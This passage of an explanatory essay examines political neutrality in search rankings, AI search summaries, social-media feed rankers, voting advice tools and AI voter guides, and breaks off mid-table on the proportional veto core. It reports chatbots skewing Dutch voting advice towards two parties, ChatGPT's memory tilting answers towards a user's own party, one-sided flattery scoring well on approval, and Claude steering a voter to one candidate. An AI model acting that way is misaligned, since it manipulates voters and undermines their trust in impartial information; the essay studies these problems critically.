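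Still, the two sets of findings are compatible. Epstein and Li's pages held six results each, so a user in a biased group who stayed on the first page saw only one side, whereas Draws showed users both sides. Getting both sides onto the first page therefore probably matters more than the exact order within it.

Repeated exposure to biased search results may increase their effect. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the shift in voting preferences grew from 14.3% after one search with biased results to 22.6% after three. People with firm opinions are harder to persuade and may abandon the search. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), which tested 257 people with strong views, 19% did so, and the researchers suspect that the results had provoked them.

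### What an audit of search results can find

The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, while an audit checks whether real rankings are biased. Draws and colleagues, citing five earlier studies, state that real rankings often favour particular viewpoints, and they explain how to measure this. An auditor labels each result from −3 (strongly opposed) to +3 (strongly in favour), averages the labels for the first result, the first two and so on, and compares each average with that of the whole list. Differences near the top count for more.

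This measure detects biased ordering but can miss a biased selection. A list with eight results for vouchers and two against would score well if the two were evenly spaced, because the top of the list would resemble the rest. Draws's exploratory analysis suggests that the majority view among the results people read is what sways them. An auditor therefore needs a separate standard for how many results each side should have, and each of the five definitions in the voucher example would give a different one.

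Audits are also difficult in practice. Epstein and Li point out that search engines generate results on the fly and tailor them to the user, so nobody can check after an election what voters saw unless someone recorded it at the time.

### When one answer replaces the list

Search engines increasingly put an AI-written summary above the results. *AI's Political Architecture* argues that this kind of synthesis makes AI companies more like authors than curators. A user who reads only the summary gets whatever balance of views it has, no matter how well the engine ranks the links below it.

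*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 Americans. Everyone saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, using only information already in the results.

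On a six-point scale, the summary of benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 points compared with a page without a summary, and the summary of harms lowered them by 0.40. The choice of summary therefore moved people who saw the same balanced results more than three-quarters of a point apart. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes, though the increase for benefit summaries alone could have been due to chance. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but any such effects of benefit summaries were too small to distinguish from chance.

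The researchers made these summaries one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show that summaries on real search engines favor one side. Participants also couldn't click on the results, which may have made them rely more on the summary. But the finding fits earlier work on featured snippets, the short extracts that search engines display above the links. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to adopt whatever stance a snippet took on topics such as school uniforms, and even borrowed its reasoning.

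A summary does have one advantage over a list, since it can give both sides in three sentences and leave neither in fourth place. The PARETO survey suggests that people on both sides would mostly accept such a summary. A search engine could also apply maximum equal approval to the summary and choose one of the exposure rules for the links.

By January 2026, researchers were asking whether generative AI could help people engage with opposing views. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) examines search results and AI-generated podcasts. It notes that people with strong opinions engage less with diverse viewpoints on ordinary results pages.

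### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A social media feed poses the same problem, even though the user hasn't asked a question. Platforms rank posts largely by how likely people are to click, share or keep watching. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternatives on real feeds during and after the 2024 US presidential election. A panel of academics picked three of them through a competition, and the team chose the other two.

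The team asked participants to install a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, Reddit and X before they appeared on screen. A server then reordered, removed or added posts. The final sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group with unaltered feeds. The experiment ran for six months, with surveys at sign-up, just before the election and just before the inauguration.

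| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) | Effect on daily minutes on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36* |
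| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news sources across the spectrum | −0.044* | +0.19 |

(An asterisk marks effects that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.)

Polarisation, here meaning dislike of the other party relative to one's own, fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants typically felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than the other, and the rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year. The 1.5-point estimate on its own is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, although the broader index is significant.

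The reduction was about the same for Democrats and everyone else, which matters if a platform wants to defend a new ranking as impartial. But it seems to have come as much from people feeling cooler towards their own party as from their feeling warmer towards the other. The rankers had no detectable effect on empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

On average, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So X's own ranking apparently did not maximize time on the site, and a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing its audience. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, mostly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

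The effects might be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people who post had no reason to adapt. However, only 3,739 people completed the final survey.

### The Diverse Approval ranker

Of the five rankers, Diverse Approval is closest to maximum equal approval. It worked as follows:

1. A program collected recent posts from news outlets with little slant, civic organisations, governors and members of Congress. It later added outlets with a wider range of slants.
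2. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how far an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post "valuable, interesting, and engaging".
3. Posts with at least 3 from both went into a pool, and those with a higher minimum score were more likely to be chosen.
4. When a participant opened a feed, a second model identified the civic posts, meaning those about political or social issues, and the server swapped them for posts from the pool. If less than 15% of the feed was civic, it added more.

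Choosing by the lower score applies the maximin function from the formal definition of neutrality. The ranker had no significant effect on polarisation, but it was the only ranker that reduced time on X, by half a minute from an average of about three minutes. Replacing posts can't fully explain this reduction, because Challenging Stereotypes also replaced posts and increased time on X.

This result is disappointing for bridging but isn't strong evidence against it. The margin of error is wide enough that Diverse Approval could have reduced polarisation as much as Add News appears to have done. The team also did not systematically check the AI's ratings against those of real Republicans and Democrats, and simulated survey respondents have predicted ideological differences poorly. A score of 3 is only the middle of the scale, so the pool may have been full of posts that neither party objected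 to or much wanted.

The experiment also didn't measure whether people thought their feed was fair. A ranking could reduce hostility even if one side considered it slanted, or seem fair to both sides without making them like each other any better.

### Bridging or a representative selection

Bridging selects items that both sides like. An alternative is to choose a set of items in which each large group finds something it likes, even if the other groups hate it.

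Suppose 100 people rate statements about vouchers, and only four statements can be shown. Fifty people support vouchers and 50 oppose them, including 25 parents of disabled children. The parents approve of only one statement, "Private schools can turn my child away," and no supporter approves of it. There are also four bland statements, such as "Schools should publish their results," and 35 supporters and all 25 other opponents approve of each one. Under bridging, each bland statement scores 0.50 and the parents' statement scores zero, so the bland ones fill all four places.

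A rule called justified representation forbids this. With n people and k places, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of some statement must include someone who approves of a selected one. Here n/k is 25, so the parents are entitled to a place. Proportionally representative clustering has a similar guarantee for choosing positions instead of statements.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares rules for selecting opinions, using Americans' opinions about protest. It looks at how many people approved of none of the selected opinions, whether any selected opinion had support across political groups, and how much the selection repeated itself. It also introduces a rule that spreads people evenly over the selected opinions and avoids near-duplicates.

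When there was room for only two or three opinions on a controversial question, their rule typically left the fewest people without one they approved of. Bridging left more people without one than the representative rules did, but it selected the opinions with the broadest support, as it is designed to. Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, because those opinions tended to be similar and liked by the same people.

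Only two of the six questions were controversial, and each participant rated only a few opinions, so a model filled in many of the votes. But the findings also held in complete voting data from a British citizens' assembly. Hafid and colleagues conclude that no rule is best on every measure.

### Whether bridging hides real conflict

Hafid and colleagues warn that a search for consensus can flatten conflicting preferences and erase minority voices. Stray and colleagues aim to make conflict constructive without eliminating it, and they call disagreement a basic feature of democracy. Whether a ranker meets that aim depends on how it treats posts that one side dislikes.

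Diverse Approval removed divisive posts from the main feed. If a user followed a campaign against vouchers, the feed replaced its political posts with ones that an average Republican and an average Democrat would supposedly both enjoy. The user could still visit the campaign's page, but few people look for posts they don't know exist. Uprank Bridging didn't remove any posts, so a divisive one could still appear lower in the feed.

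Judging posts by tone can still favor one side, even though it seems fairer than judging them by position. A parent whose child has just lost a school place will probably sound angrier than the official who explains the decision. If a ranker lowers posts that express moral outrage, the parent's post will get less attention and the official's will get more, even though the same rule applies to both.

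Bridging can leave disagreement visible. In the voucher search, it put a measured case from each side at the top, and the two pages flatly contradict each other. That worked because the list contained a page from each side that some opponents found useful. Where no such pages exist, as may be true of abortion, bridging will fill the top places with something blander. A platform could guard against this by reserving places for each sizeable group and using bridging only to choose among that group's posts. The parents of disabled children would then be sure of a place, which would go to whichever of their posts their opponents were most willing to read.

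## Voter guides and voting advice tools

Social media feeds show people political posts they didn't ask for. Before an election, however, many people seek out political information, and some want a tool that recommends whom to vote for.

Voting advice applications use a questionnaire to compare a person's opinions with those of parties or candidates, which they then rank by agreement. An early example was the StemWijzer, a paper-and-pencil test from the Netherlands in the late 1980s, according to *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) since 2002, is probably the best known. People used it 15.7 million times before the 2017 federal election, according to bpb's *2002 – 2021: Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*.

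According to bpb's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?*, users mark each of 38 statements "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", or skip it, and can give extra weight to the statements that matter most to them. The parties have already answered the same statements. In bpb's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014), a party gets 2 points if its answer matches the user's, 1 if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if the two answers are opposite. Weighted statements count double. Each party's result is the percentage of possible points it earned.

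Voting advice tools rank parties differently for users with different opinions, so there is no single ranking for all sides to approve. But the same procedure produces every ranking, and its designers can favour some parties through the statements they include, the weights, the scoring formula and the parties they show.

### Choosing the statements

The local news site Ddorf-Aktuell (2022) reports that a team of young voters, agency staff and experts from universities, journalism and education cut 83 draft statements to 38 for the 2022 state election in North Rhine-Westphalia. According to the University of Siegen, the final statements have to distinguish between the parties and concern issues that are vital to voters.

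Choosing only subjects that distinguish between parties makes sense for a tool that compares them, but it excludes any subject on which they all agree. A voter who disagrees with every party on such a subject won't find that out, and her match percentages will all be higher than if the subject had been included.

The number of statements per subject also acts as a hidden weight. If three of the 38 statements are about migration and one is about housing, a party that shares the user's views on migration gets three times as much credit as one that shares her views on housing. She can double the weight of the housing statement, but the three migration statements together still count for more. The Swiss tool smartvote gives voters slightly more control, with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5.

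### One voter, three parties and two formulas

Until 2025, smartvote compared voters with candidates using Euclidean distance, which squares the difference between their answers to each question, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It now uses city-block distance, which adds up the differences without squaring them (smartvote, 2026). Both methods convert the distance into a percentage, where 100% means identical answers.

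Smartvote asks some questions about public spending, with answers from "much less" (0) through "the same" (50) to "much more" (100). Here are invented answers for a voter and three parties:

| Spending on | Voter | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Roads | 75 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Defence | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Farm subsidies | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

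Party A agrees with the voter on everything except defence, where it wants the opposite. Party B would leave every budget as it is. Party B's city-block distance from the voter is 50 + 25 + 50 + 25 = 150, out of a possible 400. Its Euclidean distance is √(50² + 25² + 50² + 25²), or about 79, out of a possible 200.

| Method | Party A | Party B | Party C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block | 75% | 63% | 69% | A |
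| Euclidean | 50% | 60% | 59% | B |
| City-block, defence counted twice | 60% | 60% | 75% | C |

City-block distance treats a disagreement of 100 on one question as equal to disagreements of 25 on each of four questions. The Euclidean formula squares each disagreement, so the single large one counts for more, which favours the party with middling answers. Party C wins if the voter gives defence double weight. It would also win if the designer added a second defence question that everyone answered the same way as the first.

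Both formulas treat all the parties' answers alike. The choice between them depends on whether the voter would prefer a party that opposes her completely on one subject or one that goes halfway on everything. By picking a formula, the designer makes that value judgment for her. smartvote's *Voting recommendation* at least tells users that the percentage depends on the formula. There may be no correct formula, since *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* reports that researchers have no agreed standard for judging such a tool's accuracy. A designer could calculate both rankings and tell the user when they put different parties first.

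The Wahl-O-Mat's scoring also protects vague parties from low rankings. A party that answers "neutral" to every statement scores exactly 50% with every user who takes a side on all of them. It will seldom rank first, but it can rank last only if all its rivals score at least 50%.

According to the agency, surveys by the University of Düsseldorf show that the result exactly or roughly matches the political position of about 90% of users. The surveys measure a kind of approval, but they would not reveal unfairness to a party that the users never saw.

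### The Cologne case

In 2002 the Wahl-O-Mat included only parties that were already in parliament or polling above 3%. The bpb opened it to every party on the ballot in 2009, and its *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019) announced that all 41 parties had taken part for the European election of 26 May 2019. However, users could compare themselves with at most eight parties at a time, and had to choose them before seeing any results.

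Volt Deutschland, a small party, asked the administrative court in Cologne for an urgent order against this limit. It argued that the limit violated its constitutional right to equal opportunity. A voter who had never heard of Volt would be unlikely to include it among her eight parties, and so would not learn if it was her closest match.

The agency did not want the Wahl-O-Mat to produce a table that looked like a voting recommendation. Users could also change their eight parties as often as they liked. The same court had accepted a limit of eight in 2011, before a state election in Rhineland-Palatinate.

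This time the court sided with Volt, six days before the election. *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung* (Bäcker, 2020) summarises its reasoning. The judges now thought that the limit put smaller and less familiar parties at a disadvantage in practice. They did not see why users had to preselect eight parties for the tool to avoid making a recommendation. If the tool was meant to get people to engage with the parties' positions, the limit worked against that purpose. Letting users change their selection did not solve the problem, because they still had to make an initial selection before they knew any of the percentages.

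The agency also said it was technically impossible to change the tool before the election. The court did not find this credible, and added that it would be acceptable to switch the Wahl-O-Mat off temporarily if necessary. The agency did switch it off, as DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reports, although Volt had said it wanted the tool improved, not scrapped.

The case ended in a settlement, and the agency agreed to make the change. The day after the ruling, a member of the public had asked for the expert report showing why the change was technically impossible. The agency's reply a month later, bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), explained that "technical" had referred to the tool's educational concept as well as to software. Since the summer of 2019, users have been able to compare themselves with all the parties at once.

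Whether the old limit was neutral depends on what counts as equal treatment. Every party had the same right to be among the eight a user chose, much as Patten's cricketers had the same right as softball players to book the town's field. By that standard the limit was neutral, even though few people would choose Volt. The court instead looked at whether a party could appear in the results without already being well known. It did not require the agency to give small parties extra attention or make up for their lack of fame, so its standard was much weaker than neutrality of effect.

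The change also made the formula more important. In a list of 41 parties, users will probably pay most attention to the top few, and a party's place there now depends on its score rather than on whether the user had heard of it.

### Neutral guides that change votes

Voting advice tools influence votes, although the agency describes the Wahl-O-Mat as a source of information and not as an aid to voting. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments during Britain's 2024 general election, one in a panel survey and one inside a working voting advice tool. Using the tool gave people lasting knowledge of how close they were to the parties on policy, shifted their party preferences towards the advice, and affected how they voted. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users in nine countries, that also found significant effects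 on turnout and vote choice.

AI voter guides replace the questionnaire with a conversation. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (Mernyk and others, 2026) reports a test of one such guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas before the 2024 US election. The guide was "source-grounded", meaning that it drew its answers from a chosen body of information instead of relying only on what the model had learned in training. Its source was Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections.

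Participants rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. The researchers compared them with people who used their preferred source of election information. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that guide users were more likely to say they would vote, felt less hostile towards supporters of the other party, and chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences.

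The guide changed voting intentions, and people still thought it unbiased. These findings are consistent. For example, half of a group of 100 voters might agree with party X's policies and half with party Y's. Ten of X's natural supporters plan to vote for Y because they have misunderstood what X stands for, and four of Y's plan to vote for X because they have misunderstood Y. A guide that describes both parties accurately and corrects half of these mistakes will move five voters to X and two to Y. X gains three votes overall because more of its natural supporters were mistaken, although the guide treated both parties alike.

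A chatbot built to campaign influences voters differently. AEI describes a study in which six minutes with a chatbot trained to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That chatbot pushed everyone towards one candidate, whereas a neutral guide should move users towards the candidates they already agree with. An auditor could therefore check each user's shift against her own preferences, without requiring the parties' gains and losses to cancel out.

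A guide can match voters more closely with candidates on policy and still not be neutral, depending on which policies it covers. One that discussed only healthcare would bring voters closer to the party they agree with on healthcare, even if they agree with another party on most other issues. A guide about policies may also disadvantage a candidate whose main appeal is experience or character. And an average rating of "unbiased" could hide a gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings, so anyone who defines neutrality by approval would want to see each party's ratings separately.

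*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) tested a chatbot that used California's official voter guide to answer questions about ballot measures in 2024. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence, but had no clear effect on turnout or on which way they voted. The comparison group read the same guide in its usual digital form. In Mernyk's experiment, the comparison group could use any source, so the two groups probably got different information as well as getting it in different ways. That may explain why votes moved in Mernyk's experiment but not in this one, though voting on a ballot measure is also different from choosing a candidate.

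The political scientist Semra Sevi has also tested a voting advice chatbot in the United States and plans to adapt it for Canada. She told Macdonald (2026), "we don't persuade at all: the design is neutral on purpose." That reasonably describes the chatbot's aim and how it treats the parties, but using the chatbot could still change votes. Sevi herself says her work shows that issues matter to voters.

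### General chatbots as voting advisers

Most people who ask a chatbot about an election use a general-purpose one. On 21 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch general election, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to rely on these chatbots. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with 1,500 fictitious voter profiles. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), it asked each chatbot for the three parties that best matched a profile's policy preferences. It then compared the answers with those of two established questionnaires, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

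The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than half of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. One chatbot put one of these two parties first in over 80% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025).

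These chatbots might have passed a test that measured only their average left-right lean, because the two parties they favoured are on opposite sides and came first about equally often. But they were unfair to the other parties. They were likely to name the PVV as the closest match for voters who actually matched a smaller right-wing party, and GroenLinks-PvdA for those who matched a smaller left-wing party. Most tests of chatbots' slant come from the United States, where this kind of bias would not arise because there are only two major parties.

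TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority attributed the shortcomings to the way chatbots work. The authority did not accuse the companies of intending them. The chatbots may well have been designed to be neutral, but they still hardly ever recommended some parties.

The comparison with StemWijzer and Kieskompas is only as reliable as the statements and formulas those tools use. But a different formula mostly reorders parties that are already fairly close to the voter, so it would not plausibly match more than half of 1,500 varied profiles with the same two parties.

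In Denmark, the bias seems to run in another direction. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues at the University of Copenhagen (2026) used a newspaper's candidate test from the 2022 general election to place popular models politically, and found them in the centre or left of centre. Brandl says that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for, and that this makes them problematic as advisers.

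The Dutch government said in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that voting aids built on language models remain unreliable even with very strict instructions. One of its examples, keus.nl, ran on Claude. The government attributed the unreliability to the models predicting plausible text rather than drawing on election information that experts have checked. The American guides did have checked information, which may be why they did better. Reliable information is also harder to assemble for the local parties in hundreds of Dutch municipalities than for a few statewide races.

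Before the 2026 US midterms, much of the testing of chatbots looked for factual errors. In October, The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides and found serious errors. According to CITP's summary, the chatbots invented races and misidentified candidates. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) compares eight news reports and finds error rates from 5.1% to almost 40%. The studies asked different questions in different months, so they don't give an overall rate. Rates also varied by question type within a single October study by the organisation IFPG, from 5.1% for all voter questions to 13.9% for questions about the practicalities of voting.

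Even accidental errors affect neutrality. A model's training data usually contains far more about an incumbent senator than about a first-time candidate for the state legislature, so the model will probably make more mistakes about the newcomer. If it leaves her out of the guide, she has the same complaint as Volt.

### ChatGPT in 160 people's own accounts

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited ChatGPT on users' own accounts in the last four days before the midterms, in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the team needed the repeats to measure how much of the difference was due to memory.

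Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. CITP calls the analysis preliminary.

Some individual answers differed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The judges scored the answer 0, or neutral, with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of prescription drugs, personalisation moved the score from −1.5 to 0, removing a lean towards the Democrats.

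The judges found only two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them, since chance alone would put both in the memory-on group a quarter of the time.

ChatGPT declined to endorse anyone, but its answers still shifted slightly towards the user's party. CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and thinks the shift came from what the answers emphasised. A company that checked only for endorsements or loaded language would miss this shift.

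### Neutrality when everyone gets a different answer

The formal definition of maximum equal approval assumes that both sides rate the same reply. If a chatbot personalises its answers, Democrats and Republicans who ask the same question may rate different replies, and the definition then doesn't specify which ratings should be equal.

If each side rates only the reply it receives, the ratings reward flattery. In the PARETO survey, each side rated its own case higher than a balanced response, and the two sides gave their own cases about the same score. A chatbot that worked out which side each user was on and argued for it would therefore get higher approval than a balanced one, and almost equal approval from both sides. Fisher and colleagues call this approximation of neutrality "reflective neutrality", and it defeats the purpose of having a source both sides can trust.

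One fix is to have both sides rate every personalised version. If the lowest score counted, one-sided arguments would do badly, because the other side rated them much lower. But this would take far more ratings, and people would have to judge answers that the chatbot wrote for someone with a different life and different concerns.

Another approach is to apply the standard to the procedure. The Wahl-O-Mat gives different people different rankings, yet hardly anyone would call it partisan for that reason. Any two users who answer and weight the statements identically get the same percentages. Users also knowingly supply all the information it has about them, and can change an answer to see how the result changes. A chatbot with memory, by contrast, may infer a user's politics from an old conversation about church or trade unions without her knowing, and she has no easy way to see how this affected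 the reply.

A comparable rule for chatbots would be that users who ask the same question and state the same priorities should get the same description of the candidates, regardless of party. Testers could check this by creating pairs of accounts with different political histories. Switching memory off is a less complete test because, according to CITP, models can often still access the user's full name and approximate location.

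Such a rule has to allow some personal information. A voter in Ohio needs to hear about the candidates in Ohio. If she told ChatGPT last month that she is a nurse, she may want to know what each candidate would do about hospitals. But nurses may not lean the same way as the rest of the electorate, and focusing on hospitals may help one candidate. The slant CITP found seems to have come from emphasis, so a company can't assume that memory is harmless just because it affects only which topics come up. Asking the user what she cares about would be safer than guessing, because she would know what had shaped the answer.

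### Refusals, official links and source lists

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to refuse to discuss candidates. This prevents it from endorsing anyone or inventing an electoral race, but voters still have to choose, and those who get no help will mostly pick names they already know. Refusal also fails if it is uneven, as it was when Potter and colleagues tested models with questions about Biden and Trump.

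Many chatbots link to official election websites, though not reliably. The States United Democracy Center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed people to their state's official site less than half the time. A link is clearly the best response to questions about registration or polling places, because these questions have a correct answer and the state is responsible for it. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know which mayoral candidate shares her views on housing, because election offices don't compare candidates' positions.

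A list of sources helps with such questions and leaves the judgement to the voter. The chatbot still has to decide which voter guides to include and which to put first, which raises the problems of search rankings on a smaller scale. The voter may also keep asking questions after getting the list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter named Taylor, who asked Claude for help with the June primary. Claude gave her links to voter guides and described each race in detail. She was torn about the mayoral race and wondered how she could help stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican. Claude then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the city council member Nithya Raman.

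Taylor's goal did not settle the choice between Bass and Raman. That choice depended on a forecast, and Raman's supporters would have had good reason to object to Claude's advice. (Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt was eliminated.) One could defend the advice as an answer to Taylor's question, because she had supplied the goal, much as a Wahl-O-Mat user supplies her opinions, and Claude suggested a means. But Claude could have given her the latest polls, explained how a top-two primary works, and left the choice to her.

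Where a good questionnaire exists, a chatbot could leave the matching to the questionnaire's published formula and only explain the statements. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Weber, 2025) reports that a chatbot version of a voting advice questionnaire made users curious and encouraged them to reflect, without necessarily changing their opinions. Users liked its clear, personal explanations. Someone would have to check such explanations as carefully as the statements, because a user who asks what a wealth tax would do may change her answer after reading the reply.

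## Statements written for a divided group

A voting advice tool matches people with positions that parties already hold. A language model can also write a new statement from what a group's members have said, searching for wording that as many of them as possible will endorse. Researchers led by Google DeepMind built the best-known system of this kind and named it the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in Britain.

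### How the Habermas machine works

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions in the study.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, based on that member's opinion.
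4. The program combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, an election rule for ranked ballots, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and another Schulze vote picks the winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the members vote again.
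7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other. The machine works like a mediator who meets each party alone before proposing a text. The team trained both models on the ratings and rankings of earlier groups.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the team formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other five members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the team allowed for length. The mediators were amateurs, and neither they nor the machine could revise their statements in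 this test.

Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's statements therefore seem to have been preferred because they were better written, not because they were more neutral.

The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have preferred whichever statement came last, so the team had 50 more groups compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. The groups preferred the revisions that used their critiques.

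Groups also became less divided. The team measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's percentage from the larger's, so a group split three to two scored 20 and one split four to one scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly the effect of one person joining the larger camp in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge.

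The movement favoured majorities, which grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while minorities grew in 20–26%. This doesn't prove that the statements were slanted. The team placed every text on a line between "yes" and "no" and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. The weight of their opinions was 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones, apparently because minorities used their critiques to object. But this weight measures only a text's position on the line, and both sides may dislike a text that falls halfway between them.

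Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed nine questions in an online citizens' assembly. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The team found no significant link between these shifts and which side the statements favored, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

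### Objections and later work

Tessler and colleagues concede that the machine doesn't check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement. They also answer the worry that agreement is the wrong goal, arguing that a statement can describe several views and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their continuing disagreement.

That may not satisfy critics who object to optimising for consensus at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), one of them, Volpe, argues that Habermas himself did not want people to organise deliberation around consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy that the designers built into the machine. Their choices of training data, target and voting rule all reflect views about what deliberation is for.

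Later projects have mostly tried to involve more people or to take less of their time. A model can read hundreds of opinions, but participants still have to write, read and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating this work to AI representatives, which would have to know the views of the people they represent.

An MIT thesis, *Beyond Majority*, used simulated members of different groups to screen rewrites of policy proposals for wording that would reduce disagreement. The selected rewrite raised simulated agreement, but the simulation already matched real opinion poorly. In a separate survey, 58.1% of people agreed with a rewritten proposal, but the original wording wasn't tested for comparison, so the figure can't show that rewriting helped. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reuses opinions that 1,034 people wrote in a 2023 British experiment to study how robust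 model-written consensus statements are.

### How a majority can override everyone else

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. If some statement beats each of the others head to head, it wins, however narrow the majorities and however much the remaining voters dislike it. (If none does, the method compares chains of victories by their weakest link.)

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that such a majoritarian rule is wrong for finding common ground. They accept that minorities influenced the machine's statements on average, but want a guarantee that holds for every group.

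Tessler and colleagues chose the method because it is clone-proof, meaning that near-identical drafts can't lose by splitting the vote. Chooi and colleagues describe how this can backfire. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, because the other 99 count as one.

### The proportional veto core

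Chooi and colleagues propose a condition that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition of voters the power to block a share of the alternatives roughly equal to its share of the electorate. Let there be n voters and m statements. A coalition of t voters blocks a statement if there is a set of s other statements that all its members prefer to it, and

s/m > 1 − t/n

The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no coalition can block. For example, a coalition of 30% of the group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 70% of all possible statements.

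Suppose seven people support school vouchers, three oppose them, and the group must choose among ten statements. Everyone in a camp ranks the statements the same way, and the two camps' rankings are exact opposites.

| Statement | Supporters' rank | Opponents' rank | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
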